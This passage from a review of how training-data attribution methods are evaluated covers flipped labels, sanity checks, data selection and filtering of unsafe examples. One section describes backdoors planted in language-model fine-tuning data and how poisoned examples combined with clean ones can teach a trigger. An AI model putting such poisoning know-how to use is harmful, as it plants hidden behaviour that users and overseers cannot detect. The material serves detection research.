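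Tailor and colleagues put a small patch on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and moved each image's label to the next class in a fixed cycle, so that patched cats became "deer". Each class had its own patch. The trained network misclassified nearly all patched test images, while its accuracy on ordinary images did not change. For each of 100 patched queries, the correct answer was the 50 patched training images from the same original class:

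| Method | Recall@50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| RepSim | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Information gain | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| EK-FAC | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK, one model | 0.009 | 0.189 |

EK-FAC often ranked one patched image near the top but found only about three of the 50 patched images. One likely reason is the factor $1-p$, which also lowered recall on planted facts. The two information methods avoid this factor by using gradients of the network's raw output.

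Redundancy may also contribute, as it does with near-duplicates in the top-removal test. The model learns the same response from all fifty images, so each one's leave-one-out effect is probably close to zero. The known cause is the whole set, so a method that correctly estimates the effects of individual images can still have low recall.

The test was probably also easier than it looks. Fifty images drawn at random from all 50,000 would contain 0.1% of the correct ones on average, but the random ranking found 1.1%. That fits a pool of about 5,000 candidates, so each method probably searched a single class, as in the same team's removal test. If that class was the query's altered label, the pool mixed patched cats with genuine deer, and a similarity ranking could have picked out the cats without detecting the patch.

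### Backdoored language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted several kinds of corruption in the fine-tuning data of three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the backdoor, they took 5,000 ordinary instructions, added a trigger to 250 of them and changed the sentiment of the replies. In other experiments, they planted 250 harmful replies among 5,000 examples, or 100 examples among 1,000 that gave the wrong chemical symbol for silver. The table shows the share of the planted set that each method ranked highest on Qwen2.5-7B, counting as many top-ranked examples as there were planted ones:

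| Method | Backdoor | Harmful replies | Wrong symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence function | 4.8% | 10.7% | 43.4% |
| LoGRA | 5.4% | 12.3% | 52.7% |
| TracIn | 6.5% | 21.0% | 46.3% |
| LESS | 7.7% | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| RepT | 99.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity after applying the optimiser's rescaling. RepT, the team's own method, compares examples by both the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that state at the start of the reply. Results for the backdoor were similar on the other two models, where RepT found at least 99.8% of the planted examples and no other method found more than 7.2%.

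The same influence function performed at chance on the backdoor but found over 40% of the wrong symbols, so a method's score on one kind of corruption is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Li and colleagues attribute the poor backdoor results to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples, which differ only in the trigger and the tone of the reply.

The comparison left out text search, which would have found all 250 examples by looking for the trigger, so RepT's near-perfect score doesn't show that finding this backdoor requires access to the model. It also left out RepSim, which had done very well in an earlier study by the same team, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In that study, gradient-based methods ranked an example with the right trigger first for 72% to 82% of queries when the data contained one trigger, but for only 16% to 43% when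 it contained five, while RepSim never fell below 95%. Part of the decline may come from lower odds of a correct match by chance, if each trigger had a smaller share of the data when there were five.

### What a control model proves

Planted examples are a proven cause of a behaviour only if a control model, trained in the same way without them, lacks that behaviour. The control in the 2025 study is convincing for the backdoor, since the models responded to the trigger in over 99% of tests after training on the poisoned data and in none after training on clean data. It is less convincing for the harmful replies, because Llama-3-8B gave them to 11.4% of the test prompts after fine-tuning on clean data alone, compared with 100% after poisoning. The poisoned model might therefore have replied harmfully to those prompts even without the planted examples, so an attribution method that ranked other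 data first for them would not necessarily be wrong.

Even a clean control shows only that the planted set was necessary. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor on their own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Alone, the poisoned examples are ambiguous, because the changed behaviour could depend on the trigger or apply to the whole task. The clean examples show that it depends on the trigger. In such a case, removing either set would prevent the backdoor, yet a benchmark that counts only the poisoned examples as correct would penalise a method for crediting the clean ones. Checking for this requires training another control on the planted set alone.

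### Canaries and customised image models

A canary is a unique string, such as an invented sentence ending in a random number, that an experimenter inserts into the training data to see whether the model memorises it. No control model is needed, because a model that never saw the string would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing six random digits. A confident correct completion therefore almost certainly comes from the inserted document. But if the query repeats the start of the sentence, a text search will also find the document. Canaries also test only verbatim memorisation, where nearly the whole effect comes from one document.

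In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) created known causes for image generators by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion either on one photograph of an object or on a small group of pictures in one artistic style. They then generated new images of that object or in that style. Each fine-tuning run took about six minutes, so they could make more than 18,000 models and four million images. An attribution method then had to pick out the picture used for fine-tuning from among a million other images.

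Wang and colleagues tested general-purpose image encoders, which rank pictures by similarity without using the generator. Recall@10 ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 for objects and from 0.17 to 0.23 for styles, compared with about 0.00001 for guessing. Further training on pairs of exemplars and generated images usually raised these scores. They acknowledge that the ground truth is noisy, because images from the original training also affect the result. A picture of the customised cat draws on all the cats the model saw earlier, but the benchmark counts them as wrong answers.

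### From planted causes to ordinary influence

Flipped labels, backdoors, canaries and customised models all involve causes that are unusual and concentrated. A typical prediction depends on many ordinary examples with small effects, and a method that is good at finding outliers may be bad at finding those. For a query $z_q$, the influence function on the loss is proportional to

$$(1-p_q)(1-p_m)\;\phi_q^\top H^{-1}\phi_m.$$

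A mislabelled example has a large error factor, $1-p_m$, whatever the query, so it tends to rank highly even for predictions it does little to explain. *RelatIF*, a 2020 method that Tailor and colleagues analyse, corrects for this by dividing each score by the square roots of the two self-influences. The error factors then cancel, so outliers are less likely to dominate. But the division also gives every example a self-influence of 1, so the method can no longer use self-influence to find flipped labels. Other researchers have exploited the effect of outliers to inflate scores.

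Wang and colleagues tested how far their image benchmark generalises by fine-tuning on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs. Encoders that did well on the benchmark generally also did well with the smaller sets, but this relationship was weaker with 1,000 photographs, where each one presumably contributes less.

Retraining gave a harder test. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, took 110 images from a generator trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each image and method, they removed the top-ranked photographs, retrained from scratch and measured how much the loss on the generated image rose. With 4,000 photographs removed, the rise was as follows, in thousandths:

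| Ranking | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 |
| CLIP encoder | 6.4 |
| CLIP, tuned on customised models | 6.9 |
| DINO encoder | 8.1 |
| DINO, tuned on customised models | 8.1 |
| D-TRAK | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the generated image | 9.8 |

Tuning on customised models made no difference for DINO and little for CLIP, whose two figures each have a standard error of about 0.3. D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for image generators, clearly beat both tuned encoders in this test. On models customised with a single object, however, the tuned encoders found the exemplar more often than D-TRAK did.

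## Sanity checks that need no retraining

Some tests check only for properties that any sound attribution method should have. They take little compute and can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is good.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, used three such tests on methods that justify a prediction by showing a similar training example:

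- **Model-randomisation test.** The experimenter ranks the training examples for a query using the trained model, then replaces the weights with random ones and ranks the examples again. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores should be close to zero. A method that compares photographs pixel by pixel fails, because its scores stay the same and the correlation is 1.
- **Identical-class test.** The top-ranked example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. If the model labels a photograph "cat", a cat passes and a dog fails, even if the photograph really shows a dog.
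- **Identical-subclass test.** Before training, the experimenter merges the classes at random into two larger ones. Cats, frogs and ships might become "A", for example, and dogs, deer and trucks "B". When the model correctly labels a photograph of a cat "A", the top-ranked example should be another cat, not a frog or a ship.

Only the identical-subclass test needs an extra training run, to produce a model with merged labels.

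### Which measures passed

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two datasets each of images, text and tables, using logistic regression and small neural networks. For the class and subclass tests, they measured the share of 500 queries that passed, and repeated everything ten times. The table gives averages over datasets and models. RelatIF is an influence function with the effect of gradient size removed:

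| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| RepSim, last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| RepSim, all hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| RelatIF | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Raw inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| RepSim, last hidden layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
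| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only Grad-Cos did well on all three tests, and recommended it. On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, influence functions chose a top example from the right class for 10% of queries, no better than picking an image at random. Comparing raw inputs, which ignores the model, did better on average in both the class and subclass tests.

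The averages hide large differences between datasets. Grad-Cos passed the subclass test for 97% of queries on an MNIST network but only 43% on the CIFAR-10 network. When all ten top-ranked examples had to come from the hidden subclass, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 1%. The low CIFAR-10 scores may be partly due to the network. Hanawa and colleagues checked whether the hidden layers separated the subclasses, and on CIFAR-10 they found only vague clusters. Even an accurate attribution method may not separate cats from frogs if the network has barely learned to distinguish them.

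### Why large gradients win

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them:

$$g_q^\top g_m=\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_m\rVert\,\cos(g_q,g_m).$$

The length of the query's gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the length of each training example's gradient and its cosine similarity to the query's. Suppose the gradients of the query and nearly all training photographs have length 1. A photograph of a dog with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the query scores 0.9. An odd photograph of a truck, with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine similarity of only 0.05, scores 2.5. The truck will rank first whenever its cosine similarity to the query is above 0.02.

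Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where influence functions and Grad-Dot selected almost only the very few training images with extremely large gradients, whatever the class of the query. *RelatIF* (2020) had already reported the same outlier ranking first for different queries. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that, on MNIST with some labels corrupted, a mislabelled digit could be a strong supporting example for a 5 unless one scaled all gradients to the same length. This scaling is now common with language models too, as in TrackStar and *Influcoder* (2026).

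Gradient length does not explain every failure. Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity raised the influence functions' score on the class test from 0.09 to 0.82 on the MNIST network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 network.

Grad-Cos also has a built-in advantage on the class test. For a linear classifier, let $r$ be the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is then the product of $r$ and the input $x$, and Hanawa and colleagues show that

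$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z_q,z_m)=\cos(r_q,r_m)\,\cos(x_q,x_m).$$

The entry of $r$ for the labelled class is negative and the other entries are positive. So $\cos(r_q,r_m)$ is never negative when the two examples have the same label, but it often is when their labels differ.

This advantage requires no training. If an untrained classifier gives ten classes equal probability, $\cos(r_q,r_m)$ is 1 for examples with the same label and −1/9 for examples with different labels. Grad-Cos then ranks every example with the query's label above all others, as long as the inputs are positively correlated. Images with non-negative pixel values meet this condition. A near-perfect score on the class test is therefore weak evidence that a method has detected anything the model learned.

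### When another class matters most

The class test can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose that a model gives the dog photograph a 70% probability of "dog" and a 30% probability of "cat". One training photograph shows a dog that the model already recognises with 95% confidence, with "cat" at 5%. Another shows a deer, which the model labels "cat" with 80% probability and "deer" with 20%. If both are equally similar to the query as inputs, the linear formula gives:

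| Training photograph | $r_q^\top r_m$ | $\cos(r_q,r_m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, already learned | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Deer, mistaken for a cat | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A small training step on the deer teaches the model not to answer "cat", so it would raise the log-probability of "dog" eight times as much as a step on the other dog. Grad-Dot correctly ranks the deer first but fails the test, while Grad-Cos passes because it ranks the dog first.

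Large gradients can indicate a real effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) also note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that gradient size matters a great deal in training. They propose scaling the gradients so that a method does not overlook examples the model predicts confidently, but this also discards real differences in how large an effect each example has.

Methods that do well on the class test can do badly at finding mislabelled examples. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reports both tests on MNIST. Influence functions scored 0.107 on the class test and 0.991 at finding mislabelled images, while a gradient-similarity method scored 0.979 and 0.030. Random scores would give 0.1 and 0.5. Influence functions' tendency to rank high-loss examples highly probably explains both of their results. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. On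 CIFAR-10, influence functions restricted to the last layer scored 0.835 on the class test and 0.907 at finding mislabelled images.

Hanawa and colleagues intended only the randomisation test to measure faithfulness to the model. They intended the class and subclass tests to measure plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces users. They cite research showing that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If a system justifies the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog, users may think it is broken and ignore even its accurate predictions.

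Their argument for the subclass test is similar. Some users might accept a frog as a reason for labelling a cat "animal", but others might not group the two together. An example from the same subclass should convince everyone. Merging the classes at random keeps the result from depending on any particular grouping.

These are good reasons for someone choosing examples to show to users. They matter less to an investigator who wants to know what would have happened without a training example, because the true answer may look implausible. The tests are still a useful warning when a method returns the same few outliers for every query, because those outliers are unlikely to be the main cause of every prediction.

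### Where the randomisation test came from

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the randomisation test for methods that highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that matter to a prediction. They randomised a network's weights one block at a time, starting from the output layer, and compared the resulting maps with the original. Maps from plain gradients changed a lot. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

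Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. With this method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks. But randomisation scrambled the signs, and the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* why maps may justifiably stay similar when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers remain intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake relevant. Strongly active units also tend to keep their importance. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution,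 the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over a randomised layer carried enough of the signal to keep the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

Their other objection is that pure noise gets the best possible score. They also found that Guided Backpropagation does worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but did better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction dropped. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses it, but leaves out an image-similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

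### Applying it to training examples

Hanawa and colleagues compared the trained network with a fully random one, which avoids the objection about intact lower layers but not the one about noise. A method that gave every training example a random score would still pass, because its scores for the two networks would have a correlation close to zero. Comparing two networks trained with different seeds would be a useful control. If their scores agree well with each other but not with those from the random network, the method responds to something that training produces reliably. If the two trained networks' scores don't agree with each other either, passing the test may only mean that the scores are noisy.

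The boundary between passing and failing is also unclear. Hanawa and colleagues treated correlations within 0.088 of zero as statistically consistent with no relationship, but RepSim with cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed with correlations of 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets. The measures that failed had correlations above 0.7 on at least one dataset.

A change in the query's label can also lower the correlation. If the label stayed fixed, Grad-Cos would tend to rank examples with that label first under both trained and random weights. With ten equally common classes, two rankings that had only this in common would have a Spearman correlation of 0.27. The correlations for Grad-Cos were all within 0.07 of zero, so each network's own prediction probably served as the label, in which case randomising the weights would usually have changed the label too.

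### Scores from untrained networks

In a September 2025 study of attribution with limited access to the model, Zhang and colleagues found that scores from networks with random weights beat chance both at finding flipped labels and on the LDS. Averaging over more random networks improved TRAK's scores, while representer point selection stayed close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a removal test with a three-layer network, using 500 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and 100 queries that the trained network classified correctly. They scored the images on both trained and untrained networks, removed the top-ranked ones for each query and retrained. For every method, removing these images flipped more predictions than removing random ones, even when the scores came from untrained networks.

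The class confound in removal tests could explain much of this result. With only about 50 images per class, a ranking that put images with the query's label first could eliminate the whole class after about 50 removals. Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline as random but don't say it was restricted to the query's class. Even with a same-class baseline, scores from an untrained network of the same design would be a useful second control. If removing images by the trained network's scores flips no more predictions than removing them by the untrained network's scores, the test gives no evidence that the method benefits from what the network learned.

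But untrained networks can contain real information about influence. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a network's architecture shapes how it represents inputs even before training. Training also starts from random weights, so the gradients at those weights show how each example would change the model in its first steps. This matters more for data attribution than for saliency maps, which explain a finished model rather than the training that produced it.

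A strict randomisation test could therefore reject a perfect method. Suppose a method recovers the true effects exactly on a trained network, and its scores on an untrained network correlate at 0.2 with those effects. Its two sets of scores then also correlate at 0.2, well outside the range that Hanawa and colleagues considered consistent with zero. A correlation close to 1 would still be a bad sign, because it would mean that training had barely changed the scores.

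Zhang and colleagues ran a related experiment on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. TRAK had an LDS of 0.182 when they computed its scores on the original pretrained model and 0.161 when they used the fine-tuned one. This is not a randomisation test, because the pretrained model had already learned a great deal about language, and the gap is small enough to be chance. But TRAK could predict the results of fine-tuning without any information from it, so an LDS of 0.16 for the fine-tuned model is no evidence that TRAK detected what the model had learned from WikiText-2.

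## Success in data selection and filtering

A developer may not need attribution scores to be correct, as long as training on the highest-scored examples produces a better model or removing them makes the model safer. To test this, the experimenter selects or filters data with the scores, trains a model on the result and measures its performance. A few training runs per method are often enough, compared with hundreds for the LDS.

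However, a good result is only indirect evidence that the scores are correct. The trained model depends on which examples are chosen, so a method can misjudge the sizes and order of their effects without changing the outcome. A method can also choose good data without estimating the effect of any example, for instance by preferring well-written text.

### Choosing training data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests attribution methods in three applications: choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. It uses language models with one to eight billion parameters. In each task, a method scores the training examples against a small reference set, such as sample exam questions or unsafe replies.

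The attribution methods include Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos, LESS and EK-FAC. DataInf is an influence function with an approximation of the inverse curvature that takes less compute, and MATES trains a small network to predict how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on the reference set. BM25 and RepSim serve as general baselines, alongside classifiers built for particular tasks.

For pretraining, each method chose 100,000 of a million web passages. Jiao and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model on them for 200 steps, starting from a checkpoint at step 10,000 or 30,000, and averaged its accuracy on seven tests. For fine-tuning, each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B, separately for MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (reasoning). RDS+ is a version of RepSim that averages over all the tokens in an example:

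| Selector | Pretraining, step 10,000 | Pretraining, step 30,000 | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 47.5 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | – | – | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 47.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | – | – | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | – | – | – |
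| Classifier for educational text | 47.7 | 50.6 | – | – | – |

In pretraining, every selector beat random choice, but most differed by little more than the 0.1 points that changing the training seed can cause. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to keep the selected passages varied, and reported the best of four noise levels for each method. Because some noise levels gave results below random choice, reporting the best one slightly overstates the selectors' advantage.

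In fine-tuning, Grad-Cos and LESS scored below the average of three random selections on all three tests. The random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so these results show no benefit from gradient-based selection but don't prove that it does harm.

A further experiment suggests that better estimates of influence would not have closed the gap to the classifier, because an example's short-term effect on one reference set was not the best predictor of performance on the seven tests. At step 30,000, Jiao and colleagues directly measured how much one training step on an example changed performance on the reference set, much as the tail-patch score does, and selected passages by the result. This reached 50.4, below the 50.6 of the classifier, which ignores both the model and the reference set.

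### Filtering out harmful examples

For the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. A harder version also includes safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style.

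They also removed the 30 examples that some methods ranked highest, retrained the model without the added refusals, and had GPT-4o grade its replies. The table gives detection scores averaged over three sources of unsafe data, then the percentage of replies with the worst grade on each source. All the trained models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard is a language model that classifies unsafe text:

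| Ranking | Detection | Detection with refusals added | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.567 | 0.442 | – | – | – |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 | – | – | – |
| Nothing removed | – | – | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Trained without unsafe examples | – | – | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

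RepSim detected unsafe examples almost perfectly except when the refusals were present, which suggests that it relied heavily on topic and style. LESS was much worse at detection, but removing its top 30 examples made the model safer than removing RepSim's or WildGuard's. Finding examples that look harmful therefore seems to be a different task from finding those that make the model behave harmfully.

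The percentages are imprecise because the test sets were probably small. The figures all fit sets of 10 or 30 prompts with five replies each, so the gap between 80% and 72% on XSTest could be four replies. But LESS had the lowest rate for all nine combinations of three models and three data sources, which is unlikely to be chance. On ToxicChat, removing the examples LESS picked gave a lower rate than training without any unsafe data. Either some ordinary conversations also encouraged harmful replies, or the two training runs differed by chance.

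*DATE-LM*'s detection scores also depend on the set-up. When *Influcoder* reran the harder XSTest task on the same one-billion-parameter model, LESS still scored higher than the other gradient methods and RepSim, but DataInf's score fell from 0.392 to 0.152. LESS took 80 minutes, compared with about four for RepSim.

### Tracing false facts

Word overlap gives BM25 a large advantage on FTRACE and on the CATT benchmark of Yu and colleagues, so Jiao and colleagues designed a counterfactual task to reduce that advantage. They chose 20 pairs of answers, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced the first answer with the second in half of the relevant training examples. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. If the trained model answers "Canada" every time it is asked where Pietro Ferrero died, that question can be used as a query. The correct documents are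 the altered examples that led the model to the false answer, although they may be about cheese rather than Ferrero.

The false examples did change the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 43.6% of held-out prompts after training on them, and to 1.9% without them. The last column of the table gives the share of false answers that remained on the queries after Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples per answer and retrained the 8B model:

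| Method | Recall@50, Pythia-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.1-8B | False answers left, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | – |

Each pair has about 60 altered examples on average, so even a perfect ranking would have a Recall@50 of only about 0.8. BM25 now found the fewest correct examples on both smaller models, but word overlap still helped it find at least one, and its mean reciprocal rank was between 0.68 and 0.83.

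RepSim and Grad-Cos had the same recall on the 8B model, but removing the examples Grad-Cos picked eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing RepSim's left a fifth of them. Like Park and colleagues' removal experiment on FTRACE, this one had no control model retrained with nothing removed, so only the differences between methods are informative.

No method did best on every task in *DATE-LM*. The educational-text classifier and RDS+ did best on much of data selection, WildGuard did best at detection when refusals were present, and Grad-Cos did best at tracing false facts on the largest model.

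### What else affects a selection experiment

Part of a selector's success can come from the rule that turns scores into a training set. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), influence scores combined with quotas for data source and prompt length beat random selection by 12.2 points on GSM8K. Without the quotas, selection by influence did 12.5 points worse than random, probably because the top-scored examples were too alike. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), filling half the set at random worked better than taking only the top-scored examples in three of five instruction-tuning experiments.

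Quotas can also help without any attribution. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, drew 326,000 examples at random and got an average test score of 44.5. Drawing evenly from each data source raised the score to 47.5. A fair control for a selector with quotas is therefore random selection with the same quotas.

The number of selected examples matters too. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, used LESS to select sets of 500 to 10,000 examples. Adding the closest remaining example for each query in turn usually worked best for small sets, but the advantage shrank as the sets grew. This pattern did not hold consistently with a different pool of candidates.

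Closeness to the evaluation data is harder to separate from influence because the reference set usually resembles the test. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to select data for Llama 3.1. The average score was 76.1 when the reference examples matched the tests and 67.3 when the reference prompts came from another source, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection.

A method can predict the loss well and still select worse data. Nayak and colleagues divided the candidates into ten bands by distance from the queries and trained on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance, as expected if its influence scores are good. Yet training on the closest band gave better test results on four of five tasks when a general text encoder measured the distances than when LESS did, despite a much higher loss on the queries. Attribution scores usually estimate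 effects on a loss, so a selection benchmark based on task accuracy can penalise a method that estimates those effects well.

### Charging for the scores

Scoring training examples takes compute that could have gone into training. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compute budget of 100 units and a selector that needs 20 of them. Deciding whether to use the selector requires comparing 80 units of training on its data with 100 units on random data. Training for 100 units on each shows which data are better but leaves out the compute used for selection.

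They also derive a condition for when selection takes less compute than training on the whole pool. If the model trains on a share $\alpha$ of the pool and scoring costs a fraction $\rho$ of a full run, the condition is

$$\rho<1-\alpha.$$

*DATE-LM*'s pretraining task selects a tenth of the passages, so $\alpha$ is 0.1. Computing a passage's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so $\rho$ is about 1 for Grad-Cos and the condition fails. Selecting passages with Grad-Cos and training on them took 11 times as much compute as training on a random tenth, while training on all the passages would have taken ten times as much.

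Ivison and colleagues compared data selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million instruction examples, counting the compute for both selection and training. RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size when both used the same number of examples. At equal total compute, it did better only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. These results support data selection but not attribution, because RDS+ uses no gradients and does not estimate the effect of removing an example. LESS required too much compute to run on the full pool.

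Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested LESS at matched compute by training more than 600 models. LESS gave the best results when they counted only the training compute. When they also counted the compute used to score the data, BM25 and a small text encoder did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS became competitive when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the data for one with 70 billion. It also matched the simpler methods when the compute for its gradients was spread over ten tasks, and outperformed them with 20.

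The compute budget can also change which data are best. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) includes the budget in the selection problem, so that the budget determines both how many examples to use and which ones.

### The case for judging attribution by pretraining decisions

In their November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to steer pretraining, and that researchers should judge it by whether it improves pretraining decisions. They propose that developers look for a property that influential documents share, turn it into a filter that takes little compute, and test the filter on new data, rather than simply train more on whatever had the most influence before.

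They outline one version of this test:

1. Train a model with up to a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and attribute a chosen ability to its training documents.
2. Find a property that distinguishes the top-scored text and build a classifier for it that needs no gradients.
3. Use the classifier to select 10 billion tokens from a separate collection, and train a new model on them with at least three seeds.
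4. Compare it with models trained on data from cheaper selectors, which may spend the compute saved on attribution on more training.

The classifier must improve results on unseen tests of the ability without lowering accuracy elsewhere by more than, for example, half a percentage point. If it failed to do this for two different abilities, that would refute the position at that model size.

The main example Matlin and colleagues give is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the top-scored 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then looked at individual tokens, discounted influence that came from common words, and penalised 2% of the tokens during pretraining. Toxicity fell by a factor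 of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether the method would beat a toxicity classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used by EK-FAC is counted.

The proposed test accounts for the resources a method uses much better than most selection experiments. But it evaluates the whole procedure, including someone's interpretation of the top-scored documents. A good interpreter might find a useful property even in a poor ranking. Applying the same procedure to documents ranked by BM25 would show how much the attribution scores contributed.

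### Why usefulness can't settle credit or audits

Matlin and colleagues themselves note that even a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation that motivated it. Similarly, Luo and colleagues note that a selected set may beat random data because it contains fewer duplicates, better text or more relevant text, and the improvement alone isn't enough to tell which.

Successful data selection doesn't show that the attribution scores divide credit correctly. This matters little to a developer who only wants a better model, but a great deal when the scores are used to pay the owners of training data. Suppose a selector chooses 10,000 documents, half from each of two publishers. The trained model is the same whether the scores credit the first publisher with 90% of the benefit or 10%, so its success can't justify paying the publishers according to either split.

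An audit also needs a specific claim about which document supplied a fact. After their experiments with FakeWiki, Li and colleagues warn that a document can closely resemble an answer without having supplied its crucial fact. A filter that removes every document resembling the answer may work well, but an auditor who investigates one of them could still blame the wrong source.

Attribution can give a wrong explanation by picking out a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested for this by training small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for queries that depended on them. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or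 fact.

Retraining after filtering supports a causal claim, but only about the removed set as a whole. If removing 30 examples makes a model safer by more than the noise between training runs, some of them must have contributed to the unsafe behavior. The result doesn't show which ones did or how much each contributed, and assigning credit and auditing both require that information.

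## Resistance to deliberate manipulation of scores

If attribution scores determine who gets paid or settle an audit, someone can gain by changing them. A data seller wants higher scores, and a developer who pays sellers wants lower ones. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers, attribution companies and musicians' collecting societies have all called for payments based on attribution.

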